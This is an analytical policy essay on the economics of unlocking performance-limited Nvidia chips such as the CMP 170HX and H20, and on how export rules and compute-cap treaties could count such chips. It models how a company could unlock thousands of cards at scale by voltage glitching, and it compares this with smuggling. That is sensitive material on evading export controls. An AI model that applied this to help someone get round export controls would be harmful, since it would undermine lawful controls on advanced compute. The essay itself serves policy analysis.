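A breakable lock can still deter unlocking if breaking it costs more than the extra performance is worth. On the CMP 170HX, it costs much less. At November 2026 prices, an owner could make the mining card roughly equal to an 80-gigabyte A100 for $3,000 to $6,000, when an A100 cost about $20,000. A buyer who wanted ten thousand cards would still save on each one, provided that they could find that many and that the cards worked well together.

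### Finding a weakness and using it

Someone has to find a weakness only once, but every owner has to exploit it on each chip. Finding the weaknesses in the mining card took several people years of unpaid work. Kate credits Jon Pry and "numerous others" who had studied the GA100 die before her. Once they had published, the next owner could use that research for free.

Applying the software unlock costs almost nothing per card, because every owner runs the same program. The hardware unlock takes labour on every card and puts each one at risk.

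For a single chip, with the weakness already known, unlocking pays when

(P + L) ÷ s + U < A

- P is the price of the limited chip.
- L is the labour and equipment spent on each chip, whether or not the unlock works.
- s is the success rate, the share of chips that reach the wanted performance.
- U is upkeep, meaning whatever the unlocked chip costs to run over its life beyond what the alternative would cost.
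- A is the price of the same performance bought another way.

Dividing by s spreads the cost of the failures over the successes. If half the cards fail, the cost per working card doubles.

An owner who must first find the weakness also pays a research cost, R, which adds R ÷ N to the left side for N working chips. A $2 million research project would add $200 per chip for a company with 10,000 chips. A hobbyist with one chip would bear the full $2 million, which would make no financial sense.

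### The test on one mining card

Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU* listed the mining card at $2,500 and the 80-gigabyte A100 at $20,000. The next day, the Chinese news site HSW reported a price of about $3,000 for the mining card and said some sellers wanted more than $20,000 for an A100. Nine of Kate's ten cards delivered all 80 gigabytes, so s is 0.9. Finding a disturbance that works takes one to 48 hours, and the equipment costs about $10.

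Suppose the owner values every one of those hours at $50, and leave upkeep aside for now.

| | Lucky case | Unlucky case |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the card (P) | $2,500 | $3,000 |
| Labour and equipment (L) | $60 | $2,410 |
| Cost per working card, (P + L) ÷ 0.9 | $2,844 | $6,011 |
| A100 (A) | $20,000 | $20,000 |

Even the unlucky owner pays less than a third of the A100's price, which leaves about $14,000 for upkeep. With the unlucky figures, the success rate could fall as low as 27% ($5,410 ÷ $20,000) and unlocking would still break even.

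The 0.9 is the weakest number here. It is the share of Kate's cards on which all the memory worked, and it is a poor guide to how often a less skilled owner ruins a card while changing the fuses. But her tenth card has no value in the formula, even though it still has 64 usable gigabytes.

For many buyers, it is fairer to compare the hardware unlock with the software unlock, which gives 64 gigabytes for the price of the card alone, or $43 per gigabyte at $2,750. The hardware unlock costs between $36 and $75 per gigabyte, and an A100 costs $250 per gigabyte. Someone who only wants memory and has to pay for labour may therefore do better to buy more cards and skip the hardware unlock. The hardware unlock makes more sense for an owner who wants the extra SMs or NVLink, or who enjoys the work.

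### Sellers took much of the gain

The CMP 170HX was listed at $4,500 at the height of the mining boom (Tyson, 2021, *Nvidia CMP 170HX cryptomining flagship listed at US$4,500*). By early summer 2026, before anyone could unlock it, the price had fallen to between $150 and $200, according to owners in the forum thread *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*. One owner remembers a price of $600 on the day the software unlock became public. Another had heard that many buyers who ordered on Alibaba at $500 to $600 were then asked to pay double or cancel. Later buyers paid $1,100 to $1,300, and Digital Citizen found listings of up to $2,000 in August.

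An owner who bought at $150 and had average luck could have had an 80-gigabyte card for well under $2,000, labour included. In November the card alone cost more than that. Once an unlock is public, one would expect the price of the limited chip to rise until buyers no longer see a bargain. Rearranging the test gives the most that a buyer should pay:

P = s × (A − U) − L

With the unlucky labour figure and no upkeep, that is 0.9 × $20,000 − $2,410, or about $15,600. The actual price was a fifth of that. Perhaps most buyers planned only the software unlock. They may also have expected high upkeep, or doubted that anyone pays $20,000 for a several-year-old A100.

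This matters less for export chips, whose price Nvidia sets. A company that bought H20s before anyone found a way to unlock them would keep the whole gain.

### Ten thousand cards

Suppose a company wants 10,000 cards with 80 working gigabytes each, and make these assumptions:

- Cards cost $2,750 each, however many the company buys.
- Nine in ten succeed, so it needs 11,111.
- The search takes 24 hours per card on average and runs unattended.
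- A technician spends two hours on each card, at $50 an hour.
- The company wants to finish in 90 days.

The cards cost $30.6 million. The searches take about 267,000 hours of machine time, which 124 test stations could finish in 90 days. At $1,000 per station, the equipment costs about $0.1 million. The hands-on work takes 22,000 hours, or roughly 45 technicians for three months, and costs $1.1 million. The total is about $32 million, compared with $200 million for 10,000 A100s.

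The wide range of search times is a nuisance for a hobbyist, whose one chip might take an hour or 48 hours, but it hardly matters to a company with 11,111 chips, which can plan around the average.

Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter.

| Change | Total cost |
|---|---|
| None | $32 million |
| Someone has to watch every hour of the search | $45 million |
| Only 45% of cards succeed | $64 million |
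| Cards cost $10,000 each | $112 million |
| Each unlocked card does half the useful work of an A100 | $64 million |
| Each does a tenth of the useful work | $318 million |

No plausible labour cost changes the result, so the tedium of unlocking cards won't deter a company by itself. The result can change with how much useful work each card does. The company breaks even if each card does about 16% of what an A100 would do in the same job. For running models that fit on one card, the share is probably close to 100%, because the memory is about as fast as an A100's. A single training run across all 10,000 cards is much more doubtful, because Kate has shown NVLink working only between two cards, after extra work on the boards. If the company had to train over the slow host links, the cards might spend so much time waiting for data that the A100s would be the better buy.

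The company also has to find 11,111 cards. In the quarter that HotHardware cited, Nvidia took in $24 million from all its mining processors. That is enough to account for at most about 5,300 cards at $4,500 each, and fewer once cheaper models are counted. Mining processors sold better earlier in 2021, so more cards probably exist, but the company might have to buy a large share of those still working. If a few hundred hobbyists could push the price up tenfold, an order this large could push it much further.

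With H20s there would be no such shortage, because a large Chinese company may already own tens of thousands.

### What a data centre would have to put up with

Upkeep is small for a hobbyist who can restart a computer when it crashes. A data centre operator has to worry about faults that the owner of one card might never see. If 10,000 cards work on one job and the operator can accept one fault a day, each card has to run for an average of 10,000 days, or about 27 years, between faults.

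Nobody has tested unlocked cards to anything like that standard. The fullest published test covered eight software-unlocked cards in a rented server. All eight passed a full memory check, and the tester recorded no hard faults in "hundreds" of one-minute health samples. If that means 500 minutes, the cards ran for a combined 67 hours. When a test of T hours shows no faults, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 ÷ T faults per hour. Here that limit is one fault per card every 22 hours. The cards may be very reliable, but the test doesn't rule out rates of up to about 450 faults an hour in a 10,000-card cluster.

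When the same tester requested nearly all of the memory with very long prompts, some cards briefly reported that they needed a reset, but they recovered by themselves. Error correction in the memory would help, but the software unlock could not turn it on. HardverFokusz.hu's *80 GB VRAM-ra hackelték az Nvidia bányászkártyáját* (2026) reports that the hardware unlock can turn it on.

Keeping the unlock compatible with new drivers is a continuing cost. The developer of the software unlock stopped working on it in late November 2026, less than four months after the unlock made headlines. Volunteers still work on their own versions, and Popular AI advises owners to check which drivers are supported before updating a working system. A company would probably have to employ people to do what the volunteers do.

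The unusual A100s that turned up on Goofish, a Chinese second-hand marketplace, have 96 gigabytes of memory and 124 SMs. A commenter at Tom's Hardware relayed the experience of someone who had bought one for an AI start-up. The card worked, but not with every version of Nvidia's driver, and the driver misreported its power limit and clock speed. This is a second-hand account of one card, but wrong power readings would be a problem in a data centre, where operators use them to decide how many machines a circuit can carry.

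Power could be another problem. Tyson lists the mining card at 250 watts, and the eight-card test peaked at 254 with only 70 SMs enabled. The card version of the 80-gigabyte A100 is rated at 300 watts for 108 SMs. If power rose in proportion to the number of SMs, 124 would need about 344 watts, although this overstates the increase because memory accounts for part of the power. The operator could keep the 250-watt cap and accept lower clock speeds, or run the boards at more power than Nvidia designed them for. Across 10,000 cards, an extra 94 watts each would add almost a megawatt and require more cooling.

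Data centre operators also prefer identical machines. Kate's cards have between 120 and 126 working SMs, and one has less memory than the rest. In most large training runs, every chip must finish its share of a step before any can begin the next, so the slowest card limits the speed of the whole run. An operator could treat every card as if it had 120 SMs and accept a tolerable loss of at most 5%. Cards with only 64 gigabytes of memory would have to go to other jobs. The software unlock avoids this problem because it leaves every card with 70 SMs. In the eight-card test, speeds differed by less than 2.5%.

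Nvidia would presumably not honour a warranty on any of these cards, so the company using them would have to keep its own spares. One spare for every ten cards would add about $320 per card, which is small next to a saving of $16,000. The unlocked cards would still be cheaper even with several thousand dollars of engineering and downtime per card. High upkeep would matter more if the alternative to unlocking were cheaper.

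### The repair and memory-upgrade trade

The estimate of 45 technicians assumes that a company can hire people who can do delicate circuit-board work all day, which is probably true in China. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation in Hong Kong, Shenzhen and several other cities, found independent repair shops that salvage valuable parts from dead boards of export-controlled GPUs. The shops also modify cards by hand to hold more memory than any version Nvidia sells. One man the reporters met considered it routine to remove a GPU from its board and replace its solder balls, the hundreds or thousands of tiny contacts underneath.

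That job is harder than the soldering in Kate's method, so the shops' workers already have the skills for the hardware unlock. Gamers Nexus did not count the cards the shops modify, and its figure of "billions of dollars a year" covers the whole black market in AI chips, most of which presumably involves unmodified ones. Its reporting is good evidence that people do this work commercially, but weaker evidence that they could modify 11,111 cards in 90 days.

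Repair shops can also add memory, which no unlock can do. A gaming card's memory is in separate chips on the board, so a shop may be able to replace them with larger ones or add chips that Nvidia left off. A shop can't do this with HBM. HardverFokusz.hu reported an RTX 5090 with 96 gigabytes on Goofish in November 2026, three times the normal amount. It described the card as a special business version with professional Blackwell technology, so it may not be a repair shop's work.

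### What AI tools change

The hobbyist who repeated the hardware unlock in nearly 15 hours used AI coding tools to reproduce Kate's method, which was already public. It isn't clear how much time the tools saved. Their main effect may have been to make a less experienced person willing to try.

In a similar case from the forum thread, someone with no programming background reportedly had Anthropic's Claude get a DeepSeek model running well on four unlocked cards. After a few days, the model was generating 98 tokens (word fragments) per second. Adapting software to unusual hardware is upkeep that would otherwise require specialist engineers, so cheap AI help lowers U as well as L.

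AI-written advice can mislead too. One long post in the thread, which another user suspected was AI-written, estimated that an unlocked card would produce 2.5 to 4 word fragments per second with a 70-billion-weight model. The measured speed with a model of about that size was 27.3 per second.

For a maker, the larger concern is R, the cost of finding a new weakness, because it sets how long a lock lasts. An owner can afford the research when

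R < N × (net gain per chip)

Suppose unlocking would gain a company $8,000 per chip on 10,000 chips. It could spend up to $80 million on research into breaking the lock, so a lock that costs $500 million to break would look safe on the day of sale. If AI tools halved the cost of this research every year, it would fall below $80 million in about two years and eight months. The halving is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real rate. But attack tools keep improving after the sale, while the lock in the chip's boot ROM and fuses stays the same. A maker that wants a lock to last ten years should therefore judge it against its best guess of the tools that will exist in the tenth year.

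### Unlocking, smuggling and buying

A company that already owns limited chips has to risk them to unlock them. Let V be the value of a chip as it is, r the share that the attempt ruins, and G the price of the added performance elsewhere. If nothing else goes wrong, unlocking pays when

(1 − r) × G > L + r × V

Removing the limit on an H20's tensor cores would add about three times its existing arithmetic capacity. This example assumes that the chip costs $12,000 and that the added capacity is worth another $12,000. If a hardware attack took $1,300 of labour per chip, the company could ruin up to 45% of its chips and still break even. If it ruined 10%, it would gain $8,300 per chip. Unlocking an A800 would only give its owner faster links. If those were worth $1,000, the labour would cost more than the gain even if no chip were ruined. Nobody has publicly shown such an attack on an H20, so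 these figures indicate only how strong the incentive is.

Smuggling gives a buyer a complete chip with no soldering. The cost per delivered chip takes the same form as in the first test. It is the price plus the smuggler's charges, divided by the share of chips that arrive. Gamers Nexus describes middlemen who connect buyers with suppliers, and a buyer in the United States who strips graphics cards and ships the GPUs to Chinese companies. One smuggler tested GPUs on a rig in his car. Gamers Nexus also mentions that US authorities arrested two Chinese nationals in California for allegedly smuggling tens of millions of dollars' worth of GPUs.

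A crackdown on smuggling raises the price of this route. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reported that five-year-old A100 servers in China had tripled in price, to as much as $82,000. If a server holds eight chips, that is about $10,250 per chip, up from around $3,400. The old price was about what the hypothetical company pays for each unlocked mining card, so few buyers would have chosen the mining card over an A100. Now the A100 costs about three times as much as the mining card. This comparison is rough, because the server price includes other parts and the chips may have only 40 gigabytes each, but it suggests that stricter enforcement against smuggling makes unlocking more attractive. James also reported that buyers in China were already turning to repurposed gaming cards.

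A company that can lawfully buy enough H200s has little reason to try either route.

Unlocking chips a company already owns has one advantage over smuggling because it involves no new shipment for customs officers to find.

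## How export rules and treaties count a chip that could be unlocked

If a company unlocked the tensor cores of its H20s, the total processing performance (TPP) of those chips under US export rules would probably stay at about 2,370. The rules use the speed that a chip's maker advertises, and Nvidia's datasheet would not have changed. Countries that agreed to cap computing power would have to decide whether to count chips by advertised speed too.

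### "Programmable to have"

The Bureau of Industry and Security's October 2022 rule came closer than later versions to covering performance that a maker had locked. It applied to chips that "have or are programmable to have" a total link speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second, and whose arithmetic speed, in trillions of operations per second times the bit length, was at least 4,800.

Nvidia was addressing this wording when it said the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit. The wording also suggests that a limit in the driver alone might not have satisfied the 2022 rule, since the owner can replace the driver. Fuses are harder to classify because engineers call them one-time-programmable bits, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether Kate's voltage attack "programs" a chip.

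A technical note in the same rule supports the opposite reading. Under that note, a chip's link speed is assumed to be "the highest value the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure", and manufacturers don't advertise the speed a customer could get by defeating a lock.

The limit of 600 gigabytes per second covered all of a chip's inputs and outputs except those to its memory, so it included the connection to the host computer. On the A100, that connection adds about 63 gigabytes per second, both directions combined. Nvidia could therefore have left ten of the A100's twelve NVLink links on and stayed below the limit, at about 563 gigabytes per second. If it did make the A800 by switching off whole links, it left only eight on.

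### The thresholds in force

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security removed the link-speed test and, with it, the word "programmable". The new entry has two tiers, and a chip is in a tier if it meets the criteria in either of that tier's rows.

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
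| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

A chip is exempt if its TPP is below 4,800 and its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres. This is why the RTX 4090 D could be so much faster than the H20.

The January 2025 text uses the same numbers. The latest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026, and its summary mentions no change to them. The government can still require a licence for a chip below every threshold, as it has for the H20 since April 2025.

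In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing applications to export chips to China case by case if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. A fully unlocked H20 would have a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,000 gigabytes per second. The US government is therefore now willing to consider allowing sales to China, in limited numbers, of chips as fast as a fully unlocked H20.

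### Do switched-off units count?

The control entry has no provision for disabled units, and its phrases point in different directions. TPP is a sum over "all processing units on the integrated circuit", at the highest speed "theoretically possible". Read literally, this might include SMs that are present on the die but switched off. But the entry then assumes that the speed is the highest one the maker claims. (The 2023 text has "in annual or brochure", apparently a misprint for the earlier "in a manual or brochure", and the misprint was still there in 2025.)

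In practice, the maker's performance figure has been accepted. The A100's accepted total processing performance is 4,992, although 20 of the 128 SMs on its die are disabled. If disabled SMs and slowed tensor cores had counted, the H20 would have been far over the limit when Nvidia announced it.

Die area works the other way, because the area of a disabled SM counts in full. This gives makers a reason to lock a large die when they could have built a small one. The H20's Hopper die measures 814 square millimetres, which gives a performance density of

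2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The H20's performance density is below the lower tier's threshold of 3.2. If Nvidia had built a chip with the same speed and nothing to unlock, a die smaller than 740 square millimetres would have brought the density to at least 3.2 and put the chip in the lower tier. A die of 400 square millimetres would have put it in the upper tier. The rule is therefore stricter on the smaller chip, which nobody could unlock, than on the H20.

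Export Compliance Daily quotes an official who said the density test was meant to stop "chiplet workarounds", in which a buyer strings many small chips together to match a large one. A small, efficient die is easier to combine with others than a large one that is mostly idle. But this reasoning no longer holds if the idle part is switched on.

### Two unlocks run through the formula

Because the highest value across number formats counts, TPP amounts to

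TPP = the largest value of (speed in a format × bit length of that format)

An unlock raises a chip's TPP only if it raises this maximum. The figures below are calculated from theoretical peak speeds, in trillions of operations per second, and nobody has measured them as TPP.

| Chip | Fastest 16-bit speed | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 as sold | 330.3 | 5,285 |
| RTX 4090 with the half-speed limit removed | 330.3 | 5,285 |
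| CMP 170HX as sold | About 50 | About 800 |
| CMP 170HX after the software unlock, 70 SMs | 202 | About 3,200 |
| CMP 170HX after the hardware unlock, 124 SMs | 358 | About 5,700 |

The GeForce unlock of October 2026 did not change the RTX 4090's TPP of 5,285. It sped up only the training mode, which keeps a running total in 32 bits, and the TPP formula already counted the faster mode, which keeps its total in 16 bits.

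A small change in the definition made this unlock invisible. Since 2023 the bit length has been that of the longest *input* to the multiplication, which is 16 in both modes. In 2022 it was the longest input *or output*. Taken literally, the older wording would give the training mode a bit length of 32, and the unlock would have doubled the card's score:

before: 165.2 × 32 ≈ 5,285
after: 330.3 × 32 ≈ 10,570

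The RTX 4090 would have fallen outside the 2022 rule anyway because its links to other chips are too slow. But treaty drafters would need to decide which operations matter before choosing a formula, since a chipmaker can limit one mode of operation without limiting the mode that the formula counts.

Unlocking does change the mining card's score. The first row for the card assumes that no tensor-core mode was faster than the ordinary 16-bit arithmetic that Nvidia had left unrestricted. With 70 SMs at the full tensor rate, the card would be in the lower tier if Nvidia had sold it for data centres. The GA100 die crosses 4,800 at 104 SMs, and the card's intended market no longer exempts it from that point. Kate's cards, with 120 to 126 SMs, would score about 5,500 to 5,800 if all their tensor cores run at full speed. Her published benchmark did not test whether they do.

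If a dealer unlocked a few hundred of these cards and exported them, each card's theoretical maximum would be above 4,800, but the highest speed Nvidia has ever claimed for a CMP 170HX would not be. The rule's wording doesn't make clear which figure applies. It seems to have been written for manufacturers and their datasheets, when few people expected anyone else to change a chip's peak speed.

### A count that unlocking cannot change

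Since January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security has used a physical measure for one part of the supply chain. The bureau was concerned that a chip designer could lie to the factory about a design's speed. The factory may be unable to check, because the design file can be confidential and is hard to interpret.

The rule therefore starts from a presumption. If a factory or packaging company wants to export a logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre process or a more advanced one, or with non-planar transistors, it must presume that the chip is in the upper tier and meant for data centres. The process creates this presumption, and a low transistor count is one way to rebut it. As written in 2025, the rule gave three ways:

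- A designer that the US government has approved, or one that qualifies as authorised, supplies a datasheet showing that the chip is below the thresholds.
- The factory packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company makes the same attestation.

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor ceiling rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The company estimates the count by multiplying the die area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. This can greatly overstate the true count, so in borderline cases the company may count from the design file instead.

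Unlocking a chip cannot change its transistor count. The GA100 die has 54.2 billion transistors whether Nvidia sells it as a mining card, an A800 or an A100, and whether or not Kate has unlocked it. A designer could not get such a chip past the 30-billion-transistor test by promising to blow fuses that limit its performance.

But Nvidia doesn't have to take the test. Like AMD and Intel, it is one of the 33 designers on the original approved list, so its datasheet is enough. The government applies the harder measure to designers it doesn't know and accepts declared performance from those it trusts. That is reasonable if the worry is a front company that lies about its design, but it doesn't protect against a customer who unlocks an honestly described chip.

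The November 2026 rule gave designers that are neither approved nor authorised fewer ways to overcome the presumption. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the remaining options depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is based.

Transistor count is also a crude measure of AI performance. A large processor for ordinary computers may have as many transistors as an AI chip but do far less matrix arithmetic. This does little harm when the count is only a screening test, because an approved designer can submit a datasheet showing the chip's performance. It would matter more in a treaty that counted every transistor a state owned against that state's limit.

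### After the sale

US export rules apply to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. A company that unlocks its own chips and keeps using them for the same work does not obviously do any of these.

The position might be different if a Chinese company resold the chips. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that the easier review introduced in January covers only exports from the United States, and that applications for transfers within China still face a presumption of denial. If an unlocked H20 counted as an upper-tier chip, the company would need a licence to sell it to another company in China and should expect a refusal, though American officials would have trouble finding out about the sale.

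The November 2026 rule shows that the government can attach a duty to something that happens long after export. It requires a licence when an overseas data centre provides companies based in China or certain other countries with computing power above an aggregate TPP of 12 million. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement also applies if the data centre starts serving such customers later, and even if its operator had no part in the original export. Linked sites count as one data centre.

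The threshold of 12 million is equivalent to about 758 H100s or 2,400 A100s. It is the closest thing in current US law to the kind of total a treaty would need, and it has the same gap. Suppose an operator serves Chinese customers with 2,400 A100s, which total 11.98 million, just under the threshold. If the operator could switch on 124 SMs in each chip, as in the unusual A100s sold second-hand in China, their combined peak would be about 13.8 million, but the total calculated from Nvidia's datasheet would still be 11.98 million.

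### Motor drives, encryption and thermal cameras

Makers of other products also sell hardware with capabilities locked away, and export law has dealt with this in several ways.

Frequency changers, the electronic drives that control motor speed, are common in factories, but fast and precise ones can also run the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export controls among states, restricts drives that reach 600 hertz or more and meet certain power and precision requirements. A faster drive capped below 600 hertz can be treated as a slow one, and the rules set no standard for how strong the cap must be. The group's list also covers software and keys designed to release such a drive's full performance.

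For chips, this approach would let Nvidia keep selling H20s but would restrict any program or key that unlocked them. It could work well against the maker's own staff and distributors, who have keys that could leak. It would do little about the tools for the CMP 170HX, which hobbyists wrote and put online, because US export rules generally don't cover software that anyone can download freely.

The October 2023 text of the American export rules restricts products that get past a device's access controls to extract raw data, but it exempts those "specially designed and limited to jail-breaking or rooting", which means removing the maker's restrictions on a device such as a phone. Officials evidently saw little danger in owners unlocking their own hardware when they wrote that exception.

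Encryption rules are much stricter about the lock. The Bureau of Industry and Security treats a product as having strong encryption if the owner can already use the feature or could turn it on by any means other than secure "cryptographic activation". This is a mechanism from the maker that is tied to one item or one customer, such as a licence key that works with a single serial number. The maker must provide details on request so that officials can check whether the encryption works without activation. A device or key that performs the activation can itself be a controlled item.

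This is the most useful precedent for AI chips because it counts a product at its full capability unless the maker can show that the lock is secure. By this standard, the CMP 170HX should have counted at its unlocked performance from June 2026 at the latest, when Jon Pry's paper described a way around the lock. Arguably, it should have counted that way from the day Nvidia first sold it, since the flaw was already there. The difficulty is deciding what counts as "secure", because an encryption product is mostly at risk from customers who want a feature without paying for it, while an AI chip's lock may have to withstand attacks by a state laboratory.

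The rules for many thermal cameras are at the opposite extreme, setting a maximum frame rate without specifying how the maker must enforce it. Control lists based on the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among about 40 states, treat these cameras more leniently if their maximum frame rate is nine per second or less, which is too slow for many military uses. The same lists are stricter about thermal cameras built into cars, where one exemption requires an active mechanism that stops the camera from working when someone removes it from the vehicle. Drafters can evidently include requirements for the lock when they expect customers to tamper with the product.

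### Three ways to count 100,000 H20s

An agreement that capped each state's computing power could count a limited chip by its declared performance (the maker's figure), its measured performance (the result of inspectors' tests) or its restorable performance (what it could deliver without its removable limits).

The table applies each rule to a stock of 100,000 H20s and gives the results in H100s as sold, each with a TPP of about 15,800. The figures for restorable performance use the estimate that an H20 has 78 SMs switched on, with their tensor cores slowed by a factor of about four.

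| Counting rule | All chips still limited | Owner has secretly unlocked the tensor cores |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Measured | 15,000 | 59,000, or 15,000 if the owner puts the limit back before the test |
| Restorable, tensor cores only | 59,000 | 59,000 |
| Restorable, tensor cores and 132 SMs | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Restorable, every SM on the die | 109,000 | 109,000 |

The same warehouse of chips can therefore count as 15,000 to 109,000 H100s. These figures all measure arithmetic performance. An H20 can beat an H100 at running models, so an agreement mainly about running models would need a different unit.

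**Declared performance** is the easiest rule to apply, because inspectors need only the number of chips and their model names. The rule favours states that own many limited chips, especially a state that can unlock them in secret. Suppose the cap is 60,000 H100s. A state with 100,000 H20s has used 15,000 of its allowance and may buy 45,000 H100s. If it then unlocks the H20s' tensor cores, it has the equivalent of 104,000 H100s, 73% more than the cap, while its declarations still comply.

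**Measured performance** is fairest to an owner who has not tampered with the chips. The laboratory tests in the January 2026 rule are a precedent for using it. The Bureau of Industry and Security says they verify a product's "performance and security". If the security testing came to include an attempt to defeat the performance limit, the laboratory could also learn something about restorable performance.

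Under a treaty, inspectors would have to test chips where they are in use and control the host computer, since its owner could otherwise slow the chips down during the inspection. They would also have to agree on a test program. The unlocked mining cards reached about 80% of their theoretical speed in matrix multiplication. If inspectors measured H20s at 80% of their theoretical speed but counted H100s at their full datasheet speed, the stock of H20s would count as 12,000 H100s instead of 15,000.

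Measurement also leaves open what happens after the inspectors go home. In nuclear diplomacy, "breakout time" is how long a state would need to produce the material for a bomb once it decided to break an agreement. One can work out the same thing for chips:

breakout time = number of chips × hours per chip ÷ number of workstations

If unlocking an H20 took 24 hours of unattended searching, as in the earlier estimate for the mining card, 1,000 workstations would need 100 days to unlock 100,000 chips. Monthly inspections would probably catch this early. But if a program could remove the limit, the owner might unlock the whole stock overnight, too fast for monthly inspections to catch. So a rule based on measured performance could work for chips that have to be unlocked one at a time, but poorly for chips with limits in software.

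Counting chips by **restorable performance** removes the advantage of secret unlocking, because the unlocked speed already counts against the owner's allowance. The rule suits a state that owns mostly full-speed chips and worries about a rival's limited ones. American companies would lose a little, since an H100 would count 9% higher than it does now, while a Chinese company's H20s could count seven times higher. China would have good reason to reject the rule, particularly since its data centres are full of limited chips because of American export law.

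The rule also depends on knowing which limits can be removed. For the CMP 170HX, the best public estimate of what could be unlocked rose sharply between September and November 2026. If a treaty counted the performance that the latest known attack could unlock, a new attack could put a state over its cap without the state having done anything. A government that found a way to unlock its own chips would also be unlikely to report it. Counting every unit on the die avoids both problems, but it assumes that no lock works.

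A compromise would be to count part of the locked performance. If D is the declared figure, R the restorable one, and q the agreed chance that the owner could remove the limit during the treaty's life, then

count = D + q × (R − D)

With D at 15,000, R at 59,000 and q at one quarter, the stock would count as 26,000. Makers would gain from building better locks, because a lower q would make their chips count for less under the cap. But setting q would take judgement, and the negotiators' technical advisers could disagree about it for years.

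### Broken units

A rule that counts every unit on the die includes broken SMs, even though they cannot be switched on. This penalises makers that sell limited chips to use up imperfect dies.

Two hypothetical makers each sell 100,000 chips with 78 of 144 SMs enabled and the tensor cores slowed, as on the H20. The first disables 66 working SMs on every die, while the second uses defective dies on which only 78 SMs work. If every limit were removed, the first maker's chips would be equivalent to 109,000 H100s and the second's to 59,000, but a rule that counts whole dies would count both as 109,000. The second maker's buyers would use 50,000 H100s' worth of their allowance on hardware that can never run. They would presumably want a large discount, and the maker might prefer to scrap the dies.

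The second maker could show inspectors its factory test records, which list the SMs that failed. But the first maker could produce false records. If broken SMs lower the count, a maker has a reason to record working SMs as broken, and an outsider can't tell from the fuses which SMs failed.

Inspectors could instead pick chips at random and have the maker switch everything on, then run a test to see which SMs give correct results. They wouldn't need many. Suppose 100 randomly chosen chips have 10 broken SMs on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The 95% margin of error for the average is then

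1.96 × 5 ÷ √100 ≈ 1 SM

That is accurate enough to set a figure for all 100,000. It would work only if the inspectors chose the chips themselves, from all the batches, and if the maker had a way to reverse its own limits. Keeping one would be dangerous, because anyone who stole it could unlock the rest of the stock.

A maker could also physically cut off the unwanted SMs before selling the chip, so that neither a key nor a voltage attack could restore them. Inspectors could open a few chips to check the cuts, and the treaty could then leave those SMs out of the count, whether or not they worked before being cut off.
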